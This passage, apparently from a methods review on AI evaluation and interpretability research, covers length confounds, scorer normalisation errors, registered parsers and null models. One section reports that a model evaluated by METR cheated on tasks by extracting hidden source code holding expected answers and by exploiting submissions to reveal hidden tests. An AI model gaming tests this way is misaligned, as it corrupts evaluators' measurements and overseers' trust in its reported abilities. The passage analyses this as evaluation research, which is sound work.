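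A regression would have revealed the same problem. When Liu and Shu added mean comment length to the original model, the estimate fell from 0.0089 to 0.0024. Unlike the regression, the placebo needs no assumption about the shape of the relationship between length and similarity. However, short comments may also differ from long ones in content. If many are one-line jokes, for example, a placebo made from them would keep some of that content. Liu and Shu therefore ran a simulation in which every group and month drew on the same 8,000 long comments, cut to the lengths seen in the real data. The simulation reproduced 78% of the difference with no variation in content.

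They also simulated two groups that shared a pool of comments. In one, the typical length fell by 30% over two years and then stayed flat, while in the other it never changed. The simulation included no event in December 2022, but a significant difference appeared at that date in 55% of runs. Even with no change in length at all, 10–15% of runs were significant at the 5% level, so the original p-values were too low.

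For the corrected analysis, Liu switched to a model trained to compare sentences, sorted comments into five length bands and averaged the similarity within bands. The jump among right-wing users in r/AskConservatives shrank from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.48). Liu then ran a placebo through the corrected measure, and it correlated with the real series at only 0.17. This check was worthwhile because a common correction, subtracting the average embedding from all the others, still leaves similarity dependent on text length. In the truncation test, that correction gave a similarity of 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150.

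The corrected data are much less informative about the difference between right and left, which was the original headline claim. The estimate fell from 2.38 standard deviations to 0.04, but the design can reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 or more, so it could have missed an asymmetry as large as the one first reported. The case against the claim depends mainly on the placebo and the simulation, which show that length could have produced the reported difference. If the corrected series starts in 2021 instead of 2019, r/AskConservatives shows a rise of 0.61 standard deviations among right-wing users, but a larger rise of 0.85 among left-wing users.

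Supporting evidence in the original paper also depended on comment length. Liu had reported that comments became more uniform in word entropy, a measure of how varied their vocabulary is, and that this happened more on the right. But the spread of word entropy among right-wing users correlated at 0.98 with the spread of comment lengths, and within length bands the change was equal on the left and right. Two measures that both depend on length can agree for that reason alone, so their agreement doesn't confirm the original finding.

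All these controls are post hoc, but they overturned Liu's own finding. The original paper had also contained a warning, because when Liu tried 2,377 dates as the turning point, the release of ChatGPT ranked at about the median.

### Padding the shorter text

When researchers write the texts themselves, they can equalise length directly. *Feedback That Backfires* did this by padding a message to an agent, and Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, did it with notes in an agent's memory. Memory systems compress notes to save space, and a rumour can turn into a fact if the word "reportedly" is dropped. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms. One listed the source and the degree of certainty in labelled fields below the claim, and the other put the same information in brackets after it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compressed each note in a batch of eight, with a limit of 25 or 12 words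 per batch.

A model that had not seen the original notes then judged whether the stored version still presented the claim as uncertain. With Haiku, 30.3% of the labelled notes kept the uncertainty, compared with 14.4% of the bracketed ones. With Sonnet, the rates were 56.1% and 40.8%. Labels therefore did 15 to 16 points better on both models.

The labelled notes were also longer. Kwon first checked this by correlating the size of the effect for each claim with the difference in length between its two versions, and got r = 0.000. But the labelled template was exactly 12 characters longer for every claim, so the length difference had a standard deviation of zero. A correlation divides by the standard deviation of each variable, so this one is undefined and, as Kwon notes, the check provided no evidence about length.

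Kwon then padded the bracketed notes with the sentence "Filed with the rest." The padded notes averaged 125 characters and the labelled notes 115, so if length were responsible, the padded notes should have done best. On Haiku, padding changed the share of claims still marked as uncertain by only +0.8 points (95% confidence interval −2.5 to +3.9). On Sonnet, it lowered the share by 10.3 points. Length therefore does not explain the advantage of the labelled form, at least with this judge.

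Kwon repeated the comparison with a rule-based scorer that uses no language model. It measured the effect of padding as −1.9 points on Haiku and +5.8 on Sonnet, both opposite in sign to the original scorer's results. Kwon therefore claims that padding does not help, but not that it does harm. The rule-based result for Sonnet could still reflect an effect of length, although it is small next to the 31-point advantage for the labelled form under the same scorer. Kwon also used only one padding sentence, "Filed with the rest.", which might itself suggest that a note is unimportant. Separating the effect of length from the effect of those particular words would require testing several different sentences.

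Ruling out length left the cause of the effect unidentified. Kwon compared further versions of the notes and found that labels helped on both models, by 9.7 and 12.8 points. Writing the source and certainty as full sentences, rather than as a phrase without brackets, added 12.5 points on Haiku but only 0.6 on Sonnet. The two models would therefore have supported different explanations if studied separately.

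Kwon added the padded version after an earlier draft had attributed the whole effect to labels, so this control is post hoc. The main comparison has stronger support from a pre-registered replication. Kwon wrote 60 new claims and committed them to a public repository, with a prediction and a decision rule, before running them on Haiku. The labelled form won by 15.6 points, within the predicted range of 8 to 25. This confirms the effect, but the replication did not include the padded version, so it did not test the role of length.

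### Changing length by instruction

Naboulsi intervened on length with a registered prompt that asked for a long answer. Alam also intervened on length, to test whether supposed bias heads respond to length or to bias. Every check on the existing data in Alam's audit had supported the wrong explanation.

Alam reproduced DiffHeads, a method that prompts a model to play a character that encourages it to choose between two social groups, for instance by naming the more trustworthy one. The model answers some questions directly and others after reasoning step by step. In Alam's version, a rule labels an answer unfair if it commits to one group and fair if it declines or hedges. The method scores each attention head by how strongly its output points in a reference direction during the answer. Heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones are the supposed bias heads.

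The length map used the same scores but compared long answers with short ones and ignored the labels. Its correlation with the fairness map was −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in the second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Nine of the ten highest-scoring heads in Qwen's fairness map were also among the ten whose scores were lowest for long answers relative to short ones.

Alam then tried several variations. One scored only the first 12 tokens of every answer, another used only direct answers, and others weakened or removed the character. All of them supported the length explanation, and in one the correlation reached −0.970. But all of them also used data in which length and fairness were hard to separate, so their agreement adds very little evidence. In a random pair of one unfair and one fair answer, the unfair one was shorter in 88% to almost 100% of cases, depending on the character.

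The data lacked long unfair answers and short fair ones, so Alam designed the run with four prompts to produce them. Qwen answered the same 60 questions under each prompt. Two were the original prompts, one asking for a direct answer and the other for step-by-step reasoning. The third asked for a choice followed by a detailed explanation, and the fourth asked for one short sentence. None of the prompts mentioned fairness. Alam kept the ten heads the method had already selected. The rule could label 220 of the 240 answers.

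| Prompt | Labelled answers | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation of head score with the unfair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40 | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | 60 | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | +0.725 |

Before this run, Alam made four predictions that followed from the length explanation, but did not register them publicly. Alam correctly predicted that the scores would correlate with length at more than 0.5 in absolute value and that this correlation would persist after adjusting for the label. Alam incorrectly predicted that the scores' correlation with the label would be near zero and that no link with the label would remain after adjusting for length.

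According to Alam's abstract, length explains 1% of the variance in scores when the prompt is held fixed. This figure comes only from the one-sentence prompt, where answers averaged 10 tokens with a standard deviation of 5.6, so length varied too little to have much effect. Kwon has a more severe version of this problem, because length there was constant at 12 characters. Under Alam's direct prompt, length explains 46% of the variance (a correlation of −0.679), but most of the short answers were also unfair. The figure for step-by-step reasoning is also unreliable, because an output cap cut answers off.

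A comparison between prompts gives better evidence against the length explanation. After adjustment, scores were high under the one-sentence prompt (about 10 tokens per answer) and the step-by-step prompt (about 384), but low under the detailed-explanation prompt (about 165). If the heads tracked only length, the middle length should have produced a middle score. The choice of prompt alone explained 64% of the variance. But the prompts also differed in wording and requested format, so the experiment cannot identify which property of the prompt the scores depend on.

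The unfair label still almost coincided with the use of group words such as "men" or "women". This was partly by definition, because the rule labels an answer unfair only if it finds a group name in it. Fair answers could also name the groups, but under the one-sentence prompt 12 of 13 did not. They rejected the comparison in general terms, for example by stating that a trait does not depend on gender.

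The label and the group word correlated at 0.951 under that prompt. By the formula for collinearity, this makes standard errors about 3.2 times as large, so the 60 answers separate the two effects about as precisely as six answers would if the variables were uncorrelated. Consistent with this overlap, length and the group word together explained 53.4% of the variance, length and the label 55.0%, and all three 55.8%. More answers of the same kind would not help much. Alam suggests measuring the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed set of candidate answers, which would let researchers choose the length and wording of each candidate.

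Length also affected the scoring when Alam ablated the selected heads in Qwen to see whether its answers became fairer. Average answer length rose from 21.4 to 47.4 tokens. The labelling rule reads only the first 250 characters, and the share of answers longer than that rose from 13.8% to 47.5%. The rule's labels matched a human annotator's on 91% of answers within the limit and 70% of those beyond it. The measured rate of unfair answers rose by 1.3 points, although the method predicts a fall. Correcting for the rule's mistakes on long answers made the increase larger, up to 8.7 points. The size of the correction is very uncertain because it relies on error rates estimated from eight answers each, but none of the versions Alam tried produced the predicted fall.

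## String normalisation and other checks on the scorer

Any scorer can distort a comparison if it makes errors more often in one condition than in another, as Alam's labelling rule could because it was less accurate on long answers. A scorer that rejects a tenth of the correct answers in every condition, and accepts no wrong ones, only shrinks each difference between conditions by a tenth. If it rejects correct answers mainly in one condition, it can produce a difference in scores even when the true accuracy is the same.

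### From raw output to score

A typical scorer first extracts an answer from the model's output, for example by taking the last number in a paragraph of reasoning. It then normalises the answer, rewriting it with the same case, spacing, punctuation and number format as the answer key, and compares the two, either exactly or by a looser standard. It also needs a rule for outputs in which it finds no answer.

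Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found large scoring errors. One benchmark requires a coded severity rating on the final line, but its published scorer takes the last such rating anywhere in the response. The two rules gave different results for 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them detected a rating. Another benchmark reports several metrics without specifying which is the main one. The model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% on it when the whole answer had to match and 80.0% when only the beginning had to.

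How the scorer treats unreadable answers can matter even more. On one task, Google's Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers across 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's code leaves unreadable answers out of the denominator, so it reported a score of 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. With a repaired pipeline the model scored 70.9%, so neither earlier figure was a fair measure of its ability on the task.

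Sometimes a scorer grades error messages instead of answers. One benchmark limited answers to five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The scorer searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by chance and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

Berriche and colleagues distinguish between re-scoring, which applies a new rule to stored outputs, and re-generation, which runs the model again. Re-scoring isolates the effect of the rule because nothing else changes. This makes a scorer much easier to check than a confound such as length, provided the team has kept the raw outputs.

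### A gap that normalisation removes, and one that it creates

Suppose the team with the expense-report agent also asks it for the total owed to the employee in 100 jobs, each run with and without the supervisor sentence. The agent gets 70 totals right in each condition. Without the sentence, it writes all 70 in the answer key's format, such as 1250. With the sentence, it writes 20 of them in the style of €1,250.00. Exact matching rejects those 20, so the score is 70% without the sentence and 50% with it, and oversight seems to make the agent 20 points worse at arithmetic. If the team removes currency signs, thousands separators and zeros after the decimal point before comparing, both scores are 70%.

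Now suppose the team writes a simpler rule that keeps only digits and decimal points, and so also deletes minus signs. Some employees received an advance and owe money back, so their correct totals are negative. Without the supervisor sentence, 10 of the agent's 30 wrong answers have the right amount but no minus sign. The agent never makes this mistake when the sentence is included. The simpler rule accepts those 10 answers, so the scores become 80% and 70%, which replaces a false gap of 20 points with one of 10.

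| Agent's answer | Correct total | Exact match | Careful normalisation | Digits and decimal points only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1250 | 1250 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| €1,250.00 | 1250 | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| 40 | −40 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted (wrongly) |
| 1520 | 1250 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

Whether exact matching is a mistake depends on the claim. If the company's payment software can read only plain numbers, €1,250.00 is a failure in practice, and the 20-point gap reflects a difference in usable output, though not in arithmetic. Berriche and colleagues checked their eight benchmarks and found that none was designed to test compliance with a format.

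Number formats have produced a false finding about model performance across languages. MGSM is a benchmark of 250 school maths problems translated into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French using popular scoring code that deletes commas and reads a full stop as a decimal point. When a model wrote two thousand as 2.000, as is normal in some languages, the code reduced it to 2.

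Better extraction raised the French score to 90.0% and left the English score unchanged, so the gap fell from 17.6 points to 7.6. The researchers also corrected mistranslated and ambiguous questions, which reduced the gap to 1.2 points, a difference of three questions. Correcting the questions without improving extraction would have left a gap of 11.6 points. Extraction had a larger effect on Gemma 3 27B in Bengali. The model often wrote its answers in Bengali digits, and its score rose from 45.2% to 86.4% once the extraction code handled them.

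These corrections are post hoc. Peter and colleagues looked for errors because the gap was surprisingly large for a language as well resourced as French and appeared in model after model. They also report that a gap remains after both repairs for GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, which scores 97.6% in English and 90.0% in Telugu. The headline claim of a general language gap therefore narrows to one about weaker models, at least on this benchmark, where the strongest models' scores are now too high to differ much between languages.

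The original code's pattern for numbers also left out the minus sign, so it would have read −40 as 40. This is harmless if no problem has a negative answer, but researchers often copy scoring code from one benchmark to another. Peter and colleagues warn that their own replacement needs revision before anyone uses it on a new task.

### How lenient a scorer should be

Simple rules cannot handle every difference in wording, so some researchers use a language model to normalise answers. *mu-bench* (2026), a benchmark for speech transcription, does this by showing the model both the transcript and the reference text. Of 20,357 transcripts that differed from the reference as written, a standard set of rules reconciled 23.2% and the language model 49.3%. However, the model also changed some real mistakes into the correct text, hiding 12 of the 263 significant errors (4.6%) among transcripts that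 people had rated.

Hiding the reference from the model did not solve the problem. In one Spanish example, the model turned the reference "52" into "cinco dos" (five two) but left "cincuenta y dos" (fifty-two) in the transcript, so a correct transcript looked wrong. This version masked 8 significant errors instead of 12, but it raised false alarms on 5.9% of the transcripts that people had judged correct despite differences in form from the reference. The researchers kept the more lenient version and also scored the raw text. No transcription service's error rate moved by more than 0.6 points, and the ranking stayed the same. That comparison is more useful than the 4.6% alone because it shows the masked errors did not favour one service over another.

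Another option is to change the question so that its answer can be worded in fewer ways. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on Australian clinical policy, with and without the relevant policy text. When the researchers read the answers marked wrong, they found eleven free-text questions on which exact matching could not distinguish a differently worded correct answer from an incorrect one. They replaced the free text with a fixed set of options, and every model's score without the policy text rose by between 0.3 and 4.8 points. However, the options also raised the chance of guessing correctly on these questions from zero to between 1.3% and 25%, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from fairer scoring and how much from the easier task. Re-scoring the old answers by hand would have avoided this problem, but it would have relied on human judgement.

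### A rhyme that was only a repetition

A scorer can parse every output correctly and still give credit for the wrong thing. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyme before it writes the line. When they steered the model at the preceding line break, the line's last word changed. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the same effect in four much smaller open models.

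In one of Jacopin's tests, the model received the first three lines of a poem and had to write the fourth. At the line break, Jacopin suppressed features associated with the poem's rhyme and added a feature for a word that didn't fit that rhyme. The features came from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. With Gemma 2 2B, for example, the poem rhymed with "about" and the injected word was "around". The registered metric counted a line as redirected if its last word rhymed with the injected word, so both "found" and "around" itself would count.

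By this metric, steering raised the number of redirected lines on Gemma from 21 to 38 out of 720. But steering also made "around" the first word of 703 of the 720 lines, so a line could count as a success merely by repeating the injected word at the end. Jacopin recounted the lines under several stricter criteria.

| Lines counted as redirected | Without steering | With steering | p |
|---|---|---|---|
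| All that end in the injected rhyme (registered) | 21 | 38 | 0.03 |
| Only if the last word is not "around" | 17 | 23 | 0.42 |
| Only if "around" does not appear before the last word | 20 | 4 | 0.0014 |
| Only if "around" does not appear at all | 17 | 0 | 0.000014 |

The second row excludes simple repetition, which accounts for 11 of the 17 extra lines, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. The effect changes sign in the last two rows. Jacopin concludes that steering removes the redirected rhymes that the model would have produced by itself.

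The flip is weaker evidence for that conclusion than its p-values suggest. The last criterion disqualifies almost every steered line regardless of its rhyme, because only 17 of the 720 steered lines did not contain "around", compared with 715 of the unsteered ones. Even if steering had no effect on rhyme, 17 lines would be expected to yield fewer than one success at the unsteered rate of 2.4%. It is safer to conclude that the apparent success of steering depended on the inserted word than that steering suppresses rhymes.

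Jacopin registered the metric and the decision criteria before the runs and labels the recount as exploratory. The main claim, that steering at the line break does not redirect the rhyme, does not depend on the recount. Jacopin had already reached that conclusion under the registered metric, because the confidence intervals with and without steering overlapped in all four combinations of model and transcoder. An earlier version of the experiment had only 20 lines per condition. Jacopin discovered the repetition after a reviewer asked for a power calculation, which led to the larger run.

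### A registered parser that discarded valid answers

Registration can also lock in a programming error. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) studied whether simulated people can help researchers choose survey questions. GPT-4.1 played each of the 1,271 people who had answered a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area, guided by their earlier answers, and responded to 22 questions planned for 2026. The researchers registered these predictions on 8 July 2026, before the new survey began, so the model could not have memorised the real answers.

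They then ranked the questions by several properties, such as the average answer or the difference between two groups, and compared each predicted ranking with the real one. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

The code behind the registered predictions had discarded valid answers to four questions. On two questions about moving home, it dropped answers that named the respondent's own city or county. On two others, about vacant lots and trust in a local university, it failed to recognise some of the five answer labels. Because the code dropped particular answers rather than a random sample, the error could bias the predictions as well as make them noisier. Bafna and colleagues recomputed the predictions from the stored responses and reported every test with both the registered and the recomputed predictions.

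| Property used for ranking | Registered parser | Corrected parser | Prediction supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.62 | 0.71 | Yes, with both |
| Variance of answers | 0.29 | 0.31 | No, with both |
| City and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 | Yes, with both |
| Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.68 | Yes, with both |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.36 | 0.08 | No, with both |
| Full-time employed and unemployed | 0.43 | 0.57 | Only with the corrected parser |

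The employment test had a registered threshold of p = 0.01. The p-value was 0.026 with the registered parser and 0.003 with the corrected one, so the correction raised the number of supported predictions from three to four out of six. The abstract includes employment among the successes and gives only the corrected figure.

The correction is a disclosed deviation, but there are good reasons to accept it. It restores clearly valid answers, uses no data from the 2026 survey and leaves the researchers few choices. It also made one result much worse, lowering the correlation for conservatives and liberals from 0.36 to 0.08. The employment result is still fragile. Only 51 unemployed people took part in 2026, and when the researchers split the human respondents into random halves, the two halves' rankings on employment correlated at only 0.55. The paper reports results with and without the correction,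 so readers can see this fragility.

### Rescoring that changed no label

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, compared five ways of instructing an agent to find a particular scientific paper from a description, testing each on 540 questions. An agent that searched with short keywords found the right paper for 24.6% of questions, compared with 17.8% for an agent told to search with the whole question. Forcing the keyword agent to look inside candidate papers before searching again left its accuracy at 24.6%.

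A language model had scored each answer by comparing the paper title the agent gave with the correct one. The record of the model's settings was incomplete, and when the code could not read the model's reply, it had counted a word of agreement as a match. Li and Zhao therefore rescored all 2,700 answers with one documented configuration that accepted only an explicit decision, and every label stayed the same.

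This rules out the undocumented settings and the fallback rule as explanations for the differences between agents. Li and Zhao point out that it does not show that the labels are right. The second judge used the same prompts and also saw only titles, so it could repeat the first judge's mistakes. Comparing papers by catalogue number revealed one such mistake. Four of the five agents had named the right paper under a different version of its title, and both rounds of title matching had rejected it. Correcting this gives each of the four one more success. The two keyword agents remain tied, and the advantage of keywords over whole questions grows from 6.85 points to 7.04.

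Li and Zhao do not describe either check as pre-registered, so it is safest to treat both as post hoc. But they rescored every answer instead of a sample, so they had little opportunity to select a favourable result.

### Three estimates from one set of runs

In the studies above, a better scorer could at least in principle recover the right label, but when a model cheats on a task, researchers have to decide what the score should mean. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem in its post of 26 June on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the number of tasks at more than 100.

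METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold.

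| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, although all the estimates use the same model outputs. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives full credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a horizon of this length, which is why the interval is so wide.

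METR calls the first treatment its "standard methodology", so it did not invent the rule to suit this model. In the post, METR does not describe the other two treatments as pre-registered, and they are best read as sensitivity analyses. The standard rule depends on METR detecting exploits, since any it missed would count as successes. METR also believes that scaffold prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

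A single headline figure would have been misleading. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, but METR says it changed no conclusions in response to their review.

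### Auditing a scorer

Before it has any results, a team can test the scorer on made-up outputs whose correct scores it knows. These should include every permitted answer, the formats a model is likely to use, near misses such as a lost minus sign, an empty output and an error message. Bafna and colleagues could have found their parsing error by passing each answer label through the code. The same test would have revealed a second error: on one question, the code scored "yes" as 0, while their registered table coded it as 1. Jacopin ran a comparable test on an intervention that replaced one set of activations with another. At a position where the two sets were identical, the replacement should have changed nothing, but in an early version it changed the output, which exposed a defect in the code.

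Once the outputs exist, someone should read a sample of both rejected and accepted answers from each condition, without knowing which condition each answer came from. In the expense-totals example, exact matching rejected 50 answers with the supervisor sentence and 30 without it. A reader would find that 20 of the 50 were correct and that none of the 30 were. Reading only rejected answers would not reveal the lost minus signs, because the simpler rule had accepted those answers.

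A hand-checked sample has to be large enough to compare conditions. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 responses from several models by hand and reports that its parser extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, with a false-positive rate of 0.9%. These figures suggest that the parser works well overall, but the remaining 1.3% is only six or seven responses, too few to show whether it failed more often on some models than on others.

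A second scorer is most informative when it works differently from the first. Li and Zhao learned more about possible errors from catalogue numbers than from a second reading of the titles. Kwon's rule-based scorer found a padding effect with the opposite sign from the one a language model had measured. The team should report how often the two scorers agree in each condition, since high overall agreement can hide a problem in one condition.

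Finally, the team should report how often the scorer failed to find an answer in each arm. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives these rates for a scorer that extracts answers with regular expressions (patterns for matching text). On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the scorer failed on 97.6% of the answers from the smallest EuroLLM model and 0.0% of those from the next size up, so readers could learn very little about the models' knowledge of science by comparing their scores. The rate can also depend on the task. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the scorer's failure rate was 0.1% on ARC-Challenge and 25.2% on GPQA, a harder test.

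The registration should state in advance how unreadable responses will be treated. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* excluded them from its accuracy figures because they reflected "genuine model issues", such as contradictory answers or endless repetition. That reason better supports counting them as wrong, since excluding them raises the score of a model that often breaks down.

If it is unclear how to count reports the scorer cannot read, the team can calculate the smallest and largest possible gaps. Suppose 70% of reports are complete with the supervisor sentence and 64% with the request for length, a gap of 6 points. Suppose also that the scorer could not read 1% of the first group and 4% of the second, and the team counted these reports as incomplete. If all the unreadable reports in the second group were complete and none in the first were, the gap would be 2 points. In the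 opposite case it would be 7. The team can still claim a positive difference between these samples, but it should give the range along with the 6 points.

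## Baselines and null models for interpretability claims

Suppose the team with the expense-report agent now trains a probe on the model's activations from just before the agent starts writing. The probe predicts with 80% accuracy whether the report will mention every failed step. But 70% of the reports do, so always predicting "yes" would be right 70% of the time. A second classifier, which uses only the number of failed steps in the job log, reaches 79%, so the probe is only one percentage point more accurate than a prediction based on that count.

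The counting classifier is a baseline, a simpler method for the same task. The team also needs a null model, which is data or components built so that the claimed effect is absent. It shows what the probe scores without that effect. If the probe had failed, the team would have needed a positive control, a case with a known effect, to check that the probe could detect it.

Much of this practice goes back to two papers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. They replaced the trained weights with random ones and, in a second test, trained networks on shuffled labels. Some popular methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have depended on what the network had learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained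 probes on a control task, in which each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising the labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed judging probes by selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

### Shuffled labels

A control task and ordinary label shuffling test different things. If the team shuffles "complete" and "incomplete" across its reports, no rule connects the activations to the labels, so accuracy on new reports shows the range of scores that chance alone produces. These scores can be quite high on a small dataset. Naboulsi's fake-citations probe, for example, scored up to 0.625 with shuffled labels. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so the probe has a rule to learn. A high score shows that the probe is powerful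 enough to memorise words, which it may also be doing on the real task.

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner used a shuffled null to evaluate a method at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The method splits a network's weights into many small pieces and groups them into mechanisms. It can group pieces that matter on the same inputs (coactivation) or pieces that affect the output in similar ways (Fisher cosine). Mayner registered Fisher cosine as the primary method and predicted that it would recover known mechanisms better than coactivation.

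On 20 published decompositions of small networks, coactivation scored 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match with the known mechanisms and 0 is chance. Fisher cosine scored −0.012 and the shuffled null −0.001. The experiment compared ten ways of grouping the pieces. Two others that use gradients, as Fisher cosine does, scored 0.248 and 0.211. Because Fisher cosine was the registered primary method, its score clearly refutes the original prediction. Without that registration, Mayner could have presented one of the other two gradient methods as the test of the geometric approach.

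### A chance level that depended on family size

Chance is harder to define when it differs from one item to the next. That problem defeated the registered measure in *HiPACE*, which treats feature absorption as a question of cost. A sparse autoencoder can represent apples, bananas and pears with one feature each or with a single feature for fruit. Suppose that k of these words are active, that each consists of a shared fruit direction plus an individual part of size α, and that every feature in use costs λ. Separate features reproduce the activation exactly and cost λk. The single feature costs only λ but misses the individual parts, which adds an error of α²k. It is cheaper when

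λ + α²k < λk, or λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With four active words and α² = 0.25, the threshold is λ = 0.33. At λ = 0.4, separate features give a loss of 1.6 and the shared feature gives 1.4, so absorption is favored. On artificial data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings. That check computed the two losses directly, so it mainly confirms the algebra. Trained autoencoders switched about where predicted in 12 of 16 settings.

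The researchers tested a real model, Pythia-160m, on 50 families of 4 to 10 words from WordNet, a database that sorts nouns into hierarchies. They predicted that families with a higher threshold would show less absorption. The registered measure of absorption was the share of a family's test prompts on which the same feature responded most strongly. A correlation between threshold and absorption of −0.6 or lower would have passed, and anything above −0.3 would have falsified the prediction. The result was +0.41 (95% confidence interval +0.13 to +0.62).

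Family size can produce a positive correlation without any absorption. If every word had its own feature, the most common feature would still account for a quarter of the prompts in a family of four, but only a tenth in a family of ten. The estimated threshold also falls with family size, because the registered formula used K, the number of words in the family, instead of the number active, and K/(K − 1) falls from 1.33 for four words to 1.11 for ten. When the researchers subtracted the chance level of 1/K, the correlations fell to about zero. The confound explains the wrong sign, but removing it does not produce the predicted effect. The researchers had committed to publishing a replication that included the larger Pythia-410m, and it also failed.

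They then developed a different measure that compares how well the autoencoder's features line up with a family's common direction versus the directions of its individual words. The correlation adjusts for family size.

| Stage | Status | Correlation | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measure | Registered | +0.41 | The prediction fails on this measure |
| New measure, discovery families | Post hoc | −0.681 at layer 6, −0.933 at layer 11 | A hypothesis worth testing |
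| New measure, unseen families | Frozen before its own run | −0.605 at layer 6, −0.914 at layer 11 | The pattern extends to other word families |

The discovery figures alone would be weak evidence because the researchers used those same families to choose a different definition of the common direction for each layer. They fixed both definitions before scoring the unseen families (75 at layer 6 and 41 at layer 11), so the holdout results do not benefit from that selection. But the holdout cannot show that the new measure is a fair translation of the theory, since the researchers designed the measure after the first translation had failed. The holdout also uses the same model and set of autoencoders. The abstract reports the new measure but omits the registered failure, which the paper describes under its limitations.

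The researchers used a null model to test whether the pattern depends on real families. They replaced the words in each family with words from other families, kept the family size where possible and recalculated the correlation 500 times. Both holdout results reached p = 0.002, the lowest value that 500 draws allow. An alternative measure at layer 11 did not pass (p = 0.108), so passing the test was not automatic. The researchers did not match the scrambled families to the real ones on word frequency or similarity of form, so either could still contribute to the correlation.

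### Random directions and planes

Interventions need a null model too. Ablating any ten attention heads may damage a model's answers, and heads in some layers matter more than heads in others. Researchers who ablate selected heads should therefore compare the effect with that of ablating random heads from the same layers.

*HiPACE* made a similar comparison with directions at layer 6. Adding a family's common direction raised the model's relative score for the category word by a median of 0.0523, while adding a random direction changed it by −0.0003, so the effect does not come from just any push of that strength. But adding the direction of an individual word also raised the score by 0.0523, which showed that the effect was not specific to the parent category. The random control could not reveal this because it was too different from the family direction.

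*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) used both a near and a distant comparison. Holonomy is how much an arrow has turned after travelling around a closed loop without being deliberately rotated. On a flat sheet it is zero, but an arrow carried around a large triangle on a globe comes back pointing in another direction. Richards measured holonomy per unit of area on small loops in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, where the geometry depends on how the next layer transforms those activations.

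Richards tested the registered hypothesis that holonomy concentrates where the model represents meaning. The test used 390 text passages and compared planes through two active features of a sparse autoencoder with planes through one active and one inactive feature. The hypothesis would be supported if the entire 95% confidence interval lay above a 25% increase, and falsified if it lay entirely below. The planes with two active features had about 26% less holonomy, with an interval from 14% to 36% less.

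The rule did not define a separate outcome for a reversal. On Richards's logarithmic scale, a 20% decrease is the same size as a 25% increase, and the interval includes smaller decreases. The registered test therefore rejects the hypothesis and shows that the difference is negative, but it does not establish that the decrease is large by the study's own standard.

Richards could not make the planned comparison with random planes. Richards compared planes only where the activation's projections onto them were similar in size, in case holonomy depends on that size. The projections onto random planes were too small to match, because a random direction in a 2,304-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given activation. The registration allowed for this problem, so Richards declared the three-way comparison undefined instead of extrapolating.

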